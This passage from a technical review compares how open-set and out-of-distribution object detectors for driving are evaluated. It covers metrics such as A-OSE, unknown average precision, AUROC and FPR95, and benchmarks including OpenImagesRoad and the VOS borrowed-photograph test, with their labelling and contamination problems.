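It is 14% at the lower threshold and 5% at the higher one, so it correctly shows the change as a loss. Like A-OSE, however, it is measured at only one threshold at a time.

To compute unknown average precision, an evaluator ranks the boxes marked "unknown" by score and applies the ordinary definition of average precision, treating "unknown" as one more class. Hosoya and colleagues favour this measure because it doesn't require choosing an operating point. A known object marked "unknown" counts as a false positive. A missed unknown object and one labelled as a known class both limit recall, so an evaluator can't tell from the final number which of these two errors the detector made.

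Unknown average precision also depends on the mix of objects in the test images. Ammar and colleagues tested OpenDet, Han and colleagues' open-set detector, on road images. Its unknown average precision was 45.4 on images with only unknown objects, but 9.3 on the full test set, which also included known objects. Unknown recall fell much less, from 82.3% to 71.5%. The detector probably drew many false "unknown" boxes on known objects, which lowers precision more than recall.

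Papers also differ in how strictly they judge a box's position. Montoya and colleagues compute unknown recall and average precision at an IoU of 0.5. *Beyond Known Objects* averages both over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers for the same boxes. A loose box around a mattress would count fully under the first rule and partly under the second. Unknown recall figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even when both use the same images.

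### Separating the position from the label

Li and colleagues describe two measures that separate finding an object from naming it. Unknown detection recall (UDR) is the share of unknown objects with a fitting box, whatever its label. Unknown detection precision (UDP) is the share of those objects that the detector marks "unknown":

$$UDR = \frac{TP_U + FN_M}{N_U} \qquad\qquad UDP = \frac{TP_U}{TP_U + FN_M}$$

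At the lower threshold in the example, the detector finds 50 of 200 unknown objects and labels 20 of those 50 as unknown, so UDR is 25% and UDP is 40%. At the higher threshold, UDR drops to 5% and UDP rises to 50%. Boxes on empty road don't affect UDP, so it isn't a precision in the usual sense, despite its name.

Ammar and colleagues extended the idea to average precision. Their class-agnostic average precision, AP_all, treats every predicted box and every labelled object as belonging to one class, then applies the ordinary formula. A deer classified as a "traffic light" therefore counts as a correct detection if the box fits.

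For many purposes that is too generous, while A-OSE is too strict. A-OSE gives the same weight to an ambulance labelled "truck" and a camel labelled "traffic cone", although the first mistake may not matter much. Ammar and colleagues therefore propose a super-class average precision, AP_sc, which uses groups of related classes such as vehicles or animals. A box on an unknown object is correct if it is labelled "unknown" or with a known class from the same group, so a helicopter can be labelled "airplane" but not "dog". AP_sc uses the ordinary average precision formula with these rules for true and false positives. It works only on images in which all the labelled objects are unknown, and the result depends on how the classes are grouped.

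Ammar and colleagues compared OpenDet with their own detector, OW-DETR++, on road images containing only unknown objects. OW-DETR++ learns from automatically generated boxes around likely objects.

| | OpenDet | OW-DETR++ |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Unknown average precision | 45.4 | 9.0 |
| Class-agnostic average precision | 32.5 | 56.4 |
| Super-class average precision | 11.7 | 37.9 |

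OpenDet and OW-DETR++ have almost equal unknown recall. OpenDet's unknown average precision is five times as high, but OW-DETR++ is clearly better on the other two measures. Ammar and colleagues conclude that OpenDet is better at recognising that an object is unknown, while OW-DETR++ is better at locating the object but often labels it as a related known class.

OpenDet's score falls when the evaluator ignores labels, which Ammar and colleagues attribute to duplicate boxes on the same object. If a deer has one box marked "unknown" and another marked "horse", the "horse" box doesn't affect unknown average precision. Without labels, the two boxes are identical, and one of them counts as a false positive. Some of OpenDet's apparent weakness at locating objects may therefore be a failure to remove duplicates.

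### AUROC and FPR95

Out-of-distribution methods use a different pair of measures, borrowed from image classification. A scoring function gives each predicted box a number, with high values meaning that the box probably belongs to a known class. The evaluator runs the detector on two sets of images, one with known objects and one that should contain only unknown objects. For any cut-off τ, the true positive rate is the share of boxes from the known images that score at least τ. The false positive rate is the same share for boxes from the unknown images:

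$$TPR(\tau) = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad FPR(\tau) = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

AUROC is the area under the curve that results from plotting TPR against FPR for every cut-off:

$$AUROC = \int_0^1 TPR\; d(FPR)$$

It equals the probability that a randomly chosen box from the known images scores higher than a randomly chosen box from the unknown images (a tie counts as half). A perfect method scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. FPR95 fixes the cut-off at the point where 95% of the boxes from the known images pass, and gives the share of boxes from the unknown images that also pass:

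$$FPR95 = FPR(\tau_{95}), \quad \text{where } TPR(\tau_{95}) = 0.95$$

Both measures use only boxes that pass the detector's confidence threshold, so a camel without a box affects neither the numerator nor the denominator.

Suppose the detector in the running example uses such a function to assign its "unknown" labels, with the cut-off at τ₉₅. Suppose also that it draws one box on each unknown object it finds and no other boxes in the unknown images. At the lower threshold, it classifies 30 of the 50 boxes on unknown objects as known, so FPR95 is 60%. At the higher threshold, it classifies five of ten as known, and FPR95 improves to 50%. FPR95 excludes the unknown objects with no box, 150 at the lower threshold and 190 at the higher one.

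Montoya and colleagues found that, in the standard test for these methods, a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no boxes in 59% of the unknown images from one collection, so its AUROC covered only the other 41%. They also show an image in which the detector misses the camels and draws a mistaken "car" box elsewhere. The test gives full credit to a scoring function that flags this box, even though nothing in the system responded to the camels.

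AUROC and FPR95 have an advantage over the other measures because they don't require labeled boxes around the unknown objects. An evaluator only has to know that the images contain no known objects, and can then count every predicted box as a mistake. But the absence of known objects is hard to guarantee. If a pedestrian appears in one of the unknown images, a correct "pedestrian" box counts against the method, and Montoya and colleagues found that the standard test contained people.

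Across their detectors, scoring methods and test sets, they also found that AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with most of the measures that use labelled unknown objects, with strengths between 0.56 and 0.70, but not with unknown precision. A good AUROC is therefore some evidence that a method handles unknown objects well, but almost no evidence that its "unknown" boxes cover real unknown objects.

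### Objects that nobody labelled in the test images

All the measures that use boxes around unknown objects depend on how thoroughly annotators labelled the test images. COCO's photographs contain many objects outside its 80 classes. If a detector correctly marks such an object "unknown" but the annotators skipped it, the box counts as a false positive.

Of the 80 boxes marked "unknown" in the example, 60 didn't match any labelled unknown object. Suppose 30 of those were on real unknown objects without labels, such as bins and bollards. The measured precision is 25%, but the true precision is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. A better detector may even get a worse score, because each unlabelled object it finds counts as a false positive.

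Missing annotations make a detector look worse at finding unknown objects, but they also lower A-OSE and WI, which makes it look better at not mistaking those objects for known classes. If the annotators had skipped ten of the 30 unknown objects that the detector labelled as known classes, A-OSE would be 20 instead of 30. The ten wrong boxes would count as ordinary false positives, raising FP from 100 to 110, and WI would fall from 0.03 to 0.02.

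Unknown recall is less sensitive to missing labels, since a predicted box on an unlabelled object doesn't lower it. But it covers only the objects that annotators chose to label. If they mostly labelled large, obvious objects, the detector's recall on small debris could be much lower than the published figure.

One response is to relabel a small set of images more thoroughly. Li and colleagues describe two such sets based on COCO. COCO-OOD has 504 images with 1,655 unknown objects and no known ones, and COCO-Mixed has 897 images with 2,533 unknown and 2,658 known objects. Both are very small compared with COCO's 164,000 images, probably because thorough labelling is slow.

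More labelling can't determine what should count as an object. Ammar and colleagues therefore limited the unknown classes in their road images to known groups and deleted classes for parts of objects. They reported unknown average precision only on those images. For their mixture of VOC and COCO, which had no definition of an unknown object, they reported only unknown recall and A-OSE.

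## Tests that withhold some classes from training

Labelling every unknown object in test images is slow, so many research teams reuse existing labels. They take a dataset with, say, ten classes of boxed objects, train the detector on six of them and treat the other four as unknown.

A team can withhold buses by deleting the bus boxes from the training annotations and relabeling those in the test annotations as "unknown". It can then count how many buses the detector labels as a known class, marks as "unknown" or misses. This takes almost no extra work and can supply tens of thousands of unknown objects.

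The team also has to decide whether to keep training images that contain a bus. If it keeps them, the buses are unlabelled, and the detector learns to treat them as background. If it removes them, the buses are unseen, but the team also loses every car and pedestrian in those images. Ammar and colleagues point out that many VOC photographs contain objects from COCO's other 60 classes, so those classes are unlabelled rather than unseen in the popular test that trains on VOC and adds them.

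Removing every training image that contains a withheld class is hardly possible for common road objects. *ORDER* (Singh, Rai and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first tests of this kind on driving datasets. It lists 69,103 of BDD100K's approximately 70,000 training images under the group "car, rider, truck", so removing them would leave almost nothing to train on.

### Which classes to hide

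The choice of hidden classes strongly affects how hard the test is. If a team hides buses in nuScenes but keeps the labels for trucks, the detector's most likely error is to label a bus as a truck, because the two look similar. If the team hides traffic cones instead, the detector has few similar classes to confuse them with and will more often draw no box. In KITTI, a hidden van would resemble the labelled cars much more than a hidden tram would.

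Studies that use the same dataset can test quite different things because they withhold different classes. In lidar research on nuScenes, for example, *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) withholds buses, construction vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles, while *A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (2025) withholds barriers, construction vehicles, traffic cones and trailers.

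Hidden classes also tend to be common, because driving datasets label common objects. Hiding barriers in nuScenes gives about 300 times as many unknown objects as hiding wheelchairs, but the detector may have seen thousands of unlabelled barriers in training. A hidden bus has wheels, windows and lights like those of the labelled cars, which should help the detector notice it. A mattress has none of these, so a good result on hidden buses is weak evidence that a detector would find a mattress.

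nuScenes itself offers a more realistic choice. A team could train on the usual ten classes and test on the boxed classes that the standard task leaves out, such as animals and debris. The objects would still be unlabelled rather than unseen, and there would be far fewer of them, but they are closer to the objects that matter.

Open-world benchmarks introduce classes in groups, and can either split related classes across groups or keep them together. *YOLO-UniOW* (2024), which presents a fast open-world detector, uses three of these benchmarks. The first splits related classes, so a detector may have been trained on cars and buses when it first encounters an unknown truck. This tests whether it can tell similar objects apart. The second keeps related classes together, so all the unknown objects come from broader categories the detector has not yet learned. An unknown animal, for example,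 tests whether a detector trained only on vehicles can detect unfamiliar objects at all. The third is based on nuScenes and includes crowded streets, bad weather and partly hidden objects.

### Road scenes with cars among the unknown objects

Singh and colleagues divided the classes of BDD100K and the Indian Driving Dataset into three groups each. They assigned the classes at random to avoid bias, which produced some strange tests. In the first BDD100K test, the known classes were pedestrians, motorcycles, traffic signs and buses, while cars, trucks, riders, bicycles, trains and traffic lights were unknown. The test images contained 50,270 known objects and roughly 136,000 unknown ones, whereas known objects outnumber unknown ones on an ordinary road.

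The second test added bicycles, trains and traffic lights to the known classes. For the Indian dataset, the known classes were first people, bicycles, trains, trucks and traffic signs, and then also traffic lights, buses, cars, riders and trailers. Motorcycles, caravans, animals, autorickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and a catch-all class for other vehicles remained unknown.

The team compared three detectors: an ordinary Faster R-CNN, the open-world detector ORE, and its own detector, ORDER. It reported A-OSE, the count of wrong labels. Dividing each count by the number of unknown objects gives a rough error rate:

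| Test | Unknown objects | Faster R-CNN | ORE | ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, 4 known classes | about 136,000 | 12,628 (9%) | 6,186 (5%) | 2,859 (2%) |
| BDD100K, 7 known classes | 107,825 | 14,738 (14%) | 5,028 (5%) | 3,353 (3%) |
| Indian dataset, 5 known classes | 96,035 | 21,539 (22%) | 13,149 (14%) | 10,353 (11%) |
| Indian dataset, 10 known classes | 40,831 | 21,134 (52%) | 13,507 (33%) | 10,879 (27%) |

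If the team's code counted boxes instead of objects, the true rates would be lower.

In the Indian dataset, the number of unknown objects fell by more than half between the two tests, but Faster R-CNN made almost as many errors. This is probably because the second detector was trained to detect cars, buses and riders, which gave it more classes to confuse with an autorickshaw or a motorcycle. The low rates on BDD100K are less impressive because nearly all the training images must have contained unlabelled cars, so the detectors had many opportunities to learn cars as background.

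Singh and colleagues did not report unknown recall, so if ORDER labelled only 2% of the unknown objects in the first test as a known class, it may have marked the other 98% "unknown" or missed them entirely. Wilderness impact, measured at a fixed recall of 80%, improved along with A-OSE on BDD100K, but not in the first Indian test (0.100 for ORDER and 0.096 for Faster R-CNN) or the second (0.065 and 0.063). ORDER had about half as many errors at a fixed confidence threshold but no advantage at a fixed recall, as would be expected if it only gave many boxes lower scores.

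ORDER's main new component, Feature-Mix, blends the features of a known object with those of an unknown one:

$$f_{mix} = \lambda f_k + (1-\lambda) f_u$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A classifier learns from these blends to recognise the unknown part, which is meant to push known and unknown objects further apart in feature space. In the first Indian test, adding Feature-Mix reduced the number of wrong labels from 13,084 to 10,563, but mean average precision on the known classes fell from 36.6 to 33.9. The team recovered about half of that loss by training on large objects before small ones, because driving images contain many small, distant objects.

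Feature-Mix needs examples of unknown objects to blend. As in ORE, the team took them from a small set of validation images with labels for both known and unknown objects. The detector therefore had help from labels that would not exist for a new kind of road user in real traffic.

*SalienDet*, tested on KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K, uses similar help. It adds a heat map of visually striking regions to the image. Such a map can highlight objects that the dataset doesn't label, and the team could not score detections of them. The team therefore trained a simple network on a small sample with labelled known and unknown objects, and highlighted only the areas that this network picked out. This makes the results easier to score, but it also directs the detector towards the objects that the test counts.

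A more recent driving test changes the location as well as the classes. *ASGS Single Domain Generalizable Open Set Object Detection via Adaptive Subgraph Searching* (2025) trains on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets, and tests on BDD100K, a dataset of American streets, with three, four or five unknown classes. Its method came first on most measures in all three versions. The design is more realistic than Singh's, since a car will meet new objects in new places, but it makes errors harder to interpret. A detector may miss an unknown object because the object's class is new or because the scene looks different.

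### The case against "detect every unknown object"

Hosoya and colleagues object that a detector has no criterion for what counts as an unknown object, and withholding a few classes from training does not answer this objection. An image classifier only has to decide whether the pictured thing belongs to a known class, but a detector must first decide which parts of the picture are things to classify. Annotators' boxes settle this for known classes, but nothing settles it for unknown ones.

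Ammar and colleagues give trees and buildings as examples of things that could be either unknown objects or background. An evaluator therefore cannot tell whether an "unknown" box around a tree is a false positive, which makes precision impossible to calculate. Hosoya and colleagues think this is why earlier studies relied on A-OSE and wilderness impact, which use only boxes with known labels.

More thorough labelling helps but doesn't provide a criterion. *Beyond Known Objects*, motivated by obstacles such as road debris and fallen cargo, introduces COCO-Open, a test set with more than four times as many unknown-object annotations as the original.

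Hosoya and colleagues propose restricting the test to one known super-class. In a test of unknown vehicles, for example, detecting anything that isn't a vehicle counts as a false positive, so an evaluator can use average precision.

The drawback is that a box around a mattress on the road then counts as an error too. In driving, another possible criterion is whether an object is in the way. A tyre needs its own box if it is lying in the lane, but not if it is on a car. A test that only hides classes cannot capture this distinction, because it depends on where the tyre is rather than on its class.

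### Hidden vehicles and traffic signs

Hosoya and colleagues built their vehicle test from Open Images, a large collection of web photographs. They divided 24 vehicle classes into four groups of six, trained on one group at a time and treated the other 18 classes as unknown. They did the same with 96 animal classes in groups of 24. For signs, they used the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, with 230 known classes and 170 unknown ones. The unknown signs included speed limits, exits and warnings about kangaroos and falling rocks.

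They compared three published methods with the simple rule from their bird test, which needs no extra training. It marks a box "unknown" if

$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} < \gamma$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the box's two highest class scores and γ is the multiple that the engineers choose. Suppose γ is 4 and an ambulance scores 0.50 for van, 0.20 for taxi and 0.05 for golf cart. The ratio is 2.5, so the rule marks it "unknown". An ordinary van with 0.80 for van and 0.10 for taxi has a ratio of 8 and keeps its label. To rank the "unknown" boxes, the team added up the three highest class scores, which gives the ambulance 0.75.

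The Open Images experiments used a γ of 4 with FCOS and 15 with Faster R-CNN. The value for Faster R-CNN is higher because its class scores share a fixed total, and the top class usually gets most of it. A box with scores of 0.90 for van and 0.07 for taxi has a ratio of 12.9, which is below 15, so the rule would mark it as unknown despite the high van score.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Hosoya and colleagues reported the average precision for unknown objects, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and over several choices of unknown classes.

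| | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Faster R-CNN with the ratio rule | 34.2 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| FCOS with the ratio rule | 41.8 | 18.7 | 4.4 |

On vehicles, OpenDet did 1.5 points worse than a Faster R-CNN that had no training for unknown objects. This gap is small compared with the variation between the four vehicle groups, but Faster R-CNN was ahead in three of them. FCOS did better than both, although its average precision on known vehicles was only 30.7, against 39.8 for Faster R-CNN. ORE almost completely failed on vehicles, even though it uses labelled unknown objects from the validation set.

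Raising γ from 4 to 10 increases FCOS's average precision on unknown vehicles to 21.9 and lowers its average precision on known vehicles by less than a point. The best γ varies between datasets and detectors. More known classes usually make the top scores less decisive, so the team used a γ of only 1.5 for FCOS on signs.

The ratio rule is weaker for objects outside a known super-class. It detects an ambulance as unknown because the detector gives van and taxi similar scores. A mattress might score only 0.02 for every class, and the detector would then discard the box before applying the rule.

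Hosoya and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to confusion between known and unknown classes rather than to badly placed boxes. This fits the design of the tests, in which unknown vehicles resemble known ones, so detectors tend to detect but misclassify them. Class confusion may not be the main source of error for debris.

The results also depend heavily on which vehicles are known. OpenDet's average precision on unknown classes was 10.2 when the known classes were bicycles, golf carts, vans, taxis, aeroplanes and motorcycles. It rose to 19.0 when they were rarer vehicles (canoes, helicopters, wheelchairs, ambulances, Segways and limousines), even though the number of training images fell from 43,270 to 6,300.

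The mix of test objects probably explains much of this. The second detector's unknown classes included bicycles, trucks and buses. Many more objects in the same 6,991 test images therefore probably counted as unknown, which made an "unknown" box more likely to be correct. A self-driving car's detector, by contrast, is trained to recognize the common vehicles and has to pick out the rare ones. Ordinary cars are not among the 24 classes, so if some appear in the test images, an "unknown" box on a car would lower the score.

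The traffic sign test shows the effect of the mix more directly, because the detector and its training images stay the same. The team split the unknown signs into sets of 55 and 115 classes. OpenDet scored 8.7 on the first set, 6.7 on the second and 14.2 when both counted as unknown. When only the first set counts as unknown, a correct "unknown" box on a sign from the second set is presumably scored as a false positive. The 9.9 in the table is the mean of these three scores, so it depends on how the unknown signs were split as well as on the detector.

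Even 14.2 is low compared with OpenDet's average precision of 51.8 on the known signs. Hosoya and colleagues considered this performance insufficient for real-world use.

### OpenImagesRoad

Ammar and colleagues thought that a single super-class was too narrow for driving, where vehicles, animals, signs and containers can all appear in one scene. They built OpenImagesRoad from Open Images photographs that contained at least one vehicle or street sign and no indoor objects. This left 228,153 images with about 1.12 million labelled objects.

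Within each super-class, the known classes are those in the more frequent half that have at least 60 examples, and the rest are unknown. This gives 50 known and 113 unknown classes. The training set excludes every image with a labelled unknown object, so that the unknown classes are absent from training images rather than present but unlabelled. This exclusion is only as reliable as the annotation, since an image with an unlabelled deer in the background could still be included.

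CEA's *OSOD benchmark* (2024), the page on which the French research organisation publishes the test, lists the classes. Some of them are:

| Super-class | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicles | car, bicycle, motorcycle, train, truck, bus, minivan, taxi | ambulance, wheelchair, golf cart, Segway, cart, snowmobile |
| Animals | dog, cat, horse | deer, sheep, camel, elephant, kangaroo |
| Street signs | street light, traffic light, billboard | street sign, stop sign, parking meter |
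| Containers | flowerpot, rubbish bin | barrel, can |

Choosing the withheld classes by frequency is much closer to real driving than Singh's random choice, because the detector is trained on cars and then tested on ambulances and deer it has never seen. But this split also includes billboards in training and leaves out stop signs, which no company would do for a real car. The unknown classes also include Christmas trees, lighthouses and sunflowers, none of which is a common hazard.

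The scheme mostly leaves out debris. It includes barrels because rubbish bins and flowerpots are known containers, but it does not cover mattresses or sofas. Ammar and colleagues also rejected images containing indoor categories such as furniture, so a photograph of a sofa lying on a motorway would not qualify.

On the road images in OpenImagesRoad, OpenDet was better at recognising unknown objects, while OW-DETR++ was better at locating them. Differences in how the two detectors learn about unknown objects can explain much of this.

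OpenDet packs the features of each known class tightly together and treats features in the sparse space between classes as a sign of an unknown object. It can mark an ambulance "unknown" without having trained on pictures of one, if the ambulance's features fall between those of trucks and minivans.

OW-DETR++ learns "unknown" from boxes that a program draws around likely objects in the training images. OpenImagesRoad's training images should contain no ambulances, wheelchairs or deer, so these boxes must cover other things, such as unlabelled objects outside the chosen super-classes. Training on them helps the detector locate a wide range of objects, including ambulances, but an ambulance still looks more like a truck than like anything in those boxes. The detector therefore draws a good box around the ambulance but often labels it "truck". OW-DETR++ scores much higher than OpenDet when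 any label from the right super-class counts as correct, which supports this explanation.

Detection of unknown objects depends on more than the quality of the automatic boxes. RandBox, an open-world detector that uses random regions as its examples of unknown objects, reached an unknown average precision of 26.0, nearly three times that of OW-DETR++, although its boxes were less accurate, with a score of 31.4 when the evaluator ignored labels. Perhaps random regions give "unknown" a broader meaning than a careful selection of likely objects does.

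If OW-DETR++ suffers because its training images lack the unknown classes, it should do relatively better when those images contain the classes without labels. Ammar and colleagues also ran both detectors on the VOC and COCO test, which meets this condition. On images with only unknown objects, OW-DETR++ had an unknown recall of 56.1%, compared with 33.4% for OpenDet, whereas the two were almost level on OpenImagesRoad. OW-DETR++ still gave a known label to more unknown COCO objects than OpenDet did, 5,685 compared with 1,536. The two tests also differ in their classes and photographs, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

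The large gap in locating objects also shrinks in ordinary scenes. On the full OpenImagesRoad test set, which contains known and unknown objects, OW-DETR++ scored 49.4 and OpenDet 48.6 when the evaluator ignored labels. OW-DETR++'s unknown average precision fell from 9.0 to 3.1. Ammar and colleagues recommend OpenDet where a system must recognise that an object is unknown, and OW-DETR++ where it mainly needs the object's position and a rough category. For an approaching car, labelling an ambulance "truck" may be good enough, and labelling a deer "horse" probably is too, provided the box is in the right place.

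## Tests that borrow unknown objects from other image collections

Evaluators who withhold classes can test only objects labelled in the same dataset, and BDD100K has no boxes for animals or debris. They can instead borrow photographs of unfamiliar objects from a different collection. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known test of this kind. The paper's first example is a moose that a detector trained on BDD100K confidently labels as a known class.

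### Counting every box as an error

The team trained a Faster R-CNN on BDD100K and ran it on 10,000 other BDD100K images, 1,880 photographs from COCO and 1,761 from Open Images. They chose the borrowed photographs so that none contained a pedestrian, car, traffic light or any other known class, and report checking them by hand. A second version of the test used a detector trained on VOC.

The team scored the results with AUROC and FPR95. They counted every box in the BDD100K images as known and every box in the borrowed photographs as unknown, even if it covered only part of an object or just background.

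The test is convenient because nobody has to label the unknown objects and every research team can use the same photographs. In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) still describe it as the standard evaluation for this task.

The results have improved a great deal. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compared old and new methods on the BDD100K version:

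| Method | AUROC, COCO photographs | AUROC, Open Images photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (a 2017 baseline) | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| VOS (2022) | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| SAFE (2023), a small network that reads the detector's features | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| PLUM (2026), Lee's own method | 95.1 | 97.5 |

Görnhardt and colleagues report an AUROC of about 98.4 on both collections, although they used a different detector and only the first 200 BDD100K images and 400 photographs from each collection. Scores this high suggest that the problem is nearly solved if AUROC is the only measure considered.

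AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on the ratio of known to unknown boxes, so they don't show what share of a detector's flags are false alarms. Lee and colleagues scored 206,339 boxes from the BDD100K images, 2,382 from the COCO photographs and 1,312 from the Open Images photographs, or about 21 boxes per driving image but only about one per borrowed photograph. FPR95 uses a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the boxes in the driving images, or about 10,300 boxes. A vehicle using that cut-off would get about one false "unknown" per image. At the same cut-off, PLUM correctly flags about 2,900 boxes in the borrowed photographs, so nearly four in five of its flags are false alarms. The share would be higher on a real road, where there are fewer unknown objects.

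Some of those false alarms may be correct. BDD100K images contain trailers, traffic cones and animals that have no class of their own, yet the test treats every box as a known object. If the detector labels a trailer "truck" and the scoring method flags the box as unknown, the test counts the flag as a false alarm.

### Known classes in the borrowed photographs

Montoya and colleagues inspected the borrowed photographs and found people or parts of people in 106 of them, dining tables in 142 and other known classes in four. "Dining table" is a VOC class, but annotators had often labelled the food and cutlery and not the table underneath. A search of the labels would not find these tables, and the manual check evidently missed many.

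BDD100K has no table class, so Montoya and colleagues removed only photographs with people when they made the version for detectors trained on it. This left 1,873 of the 1,880 COCO photographs and 1,695 of the 1,761 from Open Images, a loss of 2% overall.

He, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a larger problem in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, which uses "hallucinations" to mean confident detections of things that are not there. They counted objects instead of photographs and found that around 13% of the objects belonged to known classes.

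Both figures can be right, because a detector trained to find pedestrians is much more likely to draw a box on a person than on a pizza, and one photograph can contain several people. If each of the 66 photographs removed from the Open Images set had two correct "pedestrian" boxes, those would make up 132 of the 1,312 boxes that Lee and colleagues scored, or 10%.

Contamination on this scale would limit how low FPR95 can go. At the FPR95 cut-off, a perfect scoring method should accept 95% of known objects, including any mislabelled as unknown. If 13% of the "unknown" boxes are really on known objects, it will accept about 12% of all the "unknown" boxes, and its FPR95 cannot be lower than that. PLUM and SAFE both have an FPR95 of about 14% on the Open Images photographs. If contamination is similar for their detector, most of the errors still counted against them could be correct detections.

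Image classification has had the same problem. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a 2023 audit found known classes in more than half of the images in some test sets of supposedly unknown objects.

Contaminated photographs are easy to remove, and removing them seems to make little difference to VOS in the BDD100K version. Du and colleagues reported an AUROC of 88.5 on the Open Images photographs, and Montoya and colleagues got 88.1 after removing those with people. Photographs in which the detector draws no boxes are a bigger problem.

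### Photographs without a single box

The Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the Open Images photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs. With VOS training, these figures fell to 54% and 40%. The version trained on VOC drew no box in fewer photographs (27% and 36% without VOS), probably because VOC's 20 classes include animals and household objects.

The problem also affects detectors other than Faster R-CNN. Görnhardt and colleagues tested Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, and found that it predicted no known class in 37% to 76% of the photographs, depending on the training data and the collection.

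The detector may be right to find nothing in some of these photographs, for example if they show only a landscape, but in others it has missed an animal that fills much of the frame.

AUROC and FPR95 leave out the empty photographs and are calculated on each detector's own set of boxes, which makes it difficult to compare two detectors. In the original VOS results, for example, VOS reduced FPR95 on the COCO photographs from 60% to 44% compared with an ordinary Faster R-CNN that used the energy score. But Du and colleagues report in an appendix that VOS also draws 25% more boxes on the unknown images.

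Suppose the ordinary detector draws 100 boxes and wrongly accepts 60 of them. If the 25% increase applies equally to the COCO photographs, VOS draws 125 boxes and wrongly accepts 44% of them, or 55. The number of accepted errors falls by only about 8%, although FPR95 falls by more than a quarter. VOS also flags 70 boxes instead of 40, which is an improvement if the additional boxes are on unknown objects, but the test doesn't check that.

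A detector can also reduce its errors by drawing fewer boxes. He et al. fine-tuned a YOLO detector on synthetic unknown objects that resemble the known classes, training it to give them low objectness scores. This cut its false detections in the BDD100K test by 91%. That is a clear success if the goal is to avoid braking for cars that aren't there, but the same training may teach the detector to ignore real obstacles outside its known classes, such as a moose.

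Du and colleagues said they aimed only to ensure that any object the detector boxes belongs to a known class, not to find unknown objects. A high AUROC is reasonable evidence of success at that narrower task.

### Near, far and farther objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* still borrows photographs but uses the boxes already annotated in COCO and Open Images, so an evaluator can also count the objects the detector misses.

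For the detectors trained on VOC, Montoya and colleagues also divided the photographs by how closely their objects resemble the known classes. Zebras are "near" because they resemble horses, as are bears (which resemble dogs), laptops (televisions) and beds (sofas). Photographs without such classes are "far". The team automatically removed photographs with labelled known objects, inspected the rest by hand, and then added new photographs to both groups.

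The grouping is partly subjective. For example, forks, carrots and cups count as near because they are associated with dining tables, even though they look nothing like them.

The photographs for the BDD100K detectors form a third group, called "farther". To justify the name, Montoya and colleagues measured image similarity with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The BDD100K images were less similar to the photographs borrowed for the BDD100K detectors than the VOC images were to those borrowed for the VOC detectors. The complete test has 7,767 photographs, including 3,568 in the farther group.

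The results below are for an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the energy score. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

| Photographs | Labelled as a known class (nOSE) | Marked "unknown" | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 16.0% | 24.8% | 59% |
| COCO, far | 9.8% | 9.9% | 80% |
| COCO, farther | 2.0% | 3.0% | 95% |
| Open Images, near | 18.1% | 15.2% | 67% |
| Open Images, far | 5.8% | 6.6% | 88% |
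| Open Images, farther | 0.6% | 3.4% | 96% |

As the objects become less similar to the known classes, the detector mislabels fewer of them but also correctly marks fewer as unknown, because it misses more of them altogether. In image classification, unfamiliar classes are usually easier to recognise as unknown when they differ more from the known ones. This is because a classifier scores every image it receives, while a detector scores only the objects it has boxed.

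Because a zebra looks like a horse, the detector is likely to draw a box around it and label it "horse". The scoring method can then flag the box as suspect. A pizza looks like none of the VOC classes, so it is less likely to get a box at all.

AUROC barely reflects this difference. For the same detector and score, it falls from 86.5 on the near COCO photographs to 82.3 on the far ones, while the share of missed objects rises from 59% to 80%. On Open Images, AUROC is almost identical for the two groups.

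Comparing the near and far groups is more reliable than comparing either with the farther group, because near and far use the same detector. The farther group uses a detector trained on different images, with 10 classes instead of 20. Its higher miss rate may come as much from the different training data as from the objects.

### Results by type of scoring method

Montoya and colleagues grouped the scoring methods by the part of the detector each method uses. Output-based methods use the class scores, feature-based methods use the values from which the detector computes those scores, and mixed methods use both. Latent-space methods use values from an earlier layer of the network.

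On average across detectors, the methods correctly marked about 14% of the near unknown objects. In the farther group, output-based and mixed methods averaged about 3%, while feature-based and latent-space methods averaged about 9%.

The advantage of feature-based methods comes mostly from one detector, RT-DETR. With a feature-based method, it correctly marked about 25% of the farther objects in COCO and 15% in Open Images. With a standard Faster R-CNN, the three feature-based methods averaged 2.4% over the two collections, slightly less than the 2.7% for output-based methods. The team could not use feature-based methods with YOLOv8, so the averages for the two types of method also cover different sets of detectors.

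No method was best everywhere. GEN, an output-based method that measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, was among the best with Faster R-CNN trained on VOC. With RT-DETR, also trained on VOC, GEN marked no unknown objects in any of the four groups of photographs.

### How often BDD100K detectors mislabel unknown objects

The BDD100K results are the most relevant to driving. Montoya and colleagues measured nOSE after applying each scoring method, so an unknown object counts as mislabelled only if the method failed to flag it as unknown. Adding nOSE to unknown recall gives the approximate share of unknown objects that received any box.

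| Detector trained on BDD100K | COCO: any box | COCO: nOSE | Open Images: any box | Open Images: nOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 5–6% | 0.1–5.3% | 5% | 0.0–5.0% |
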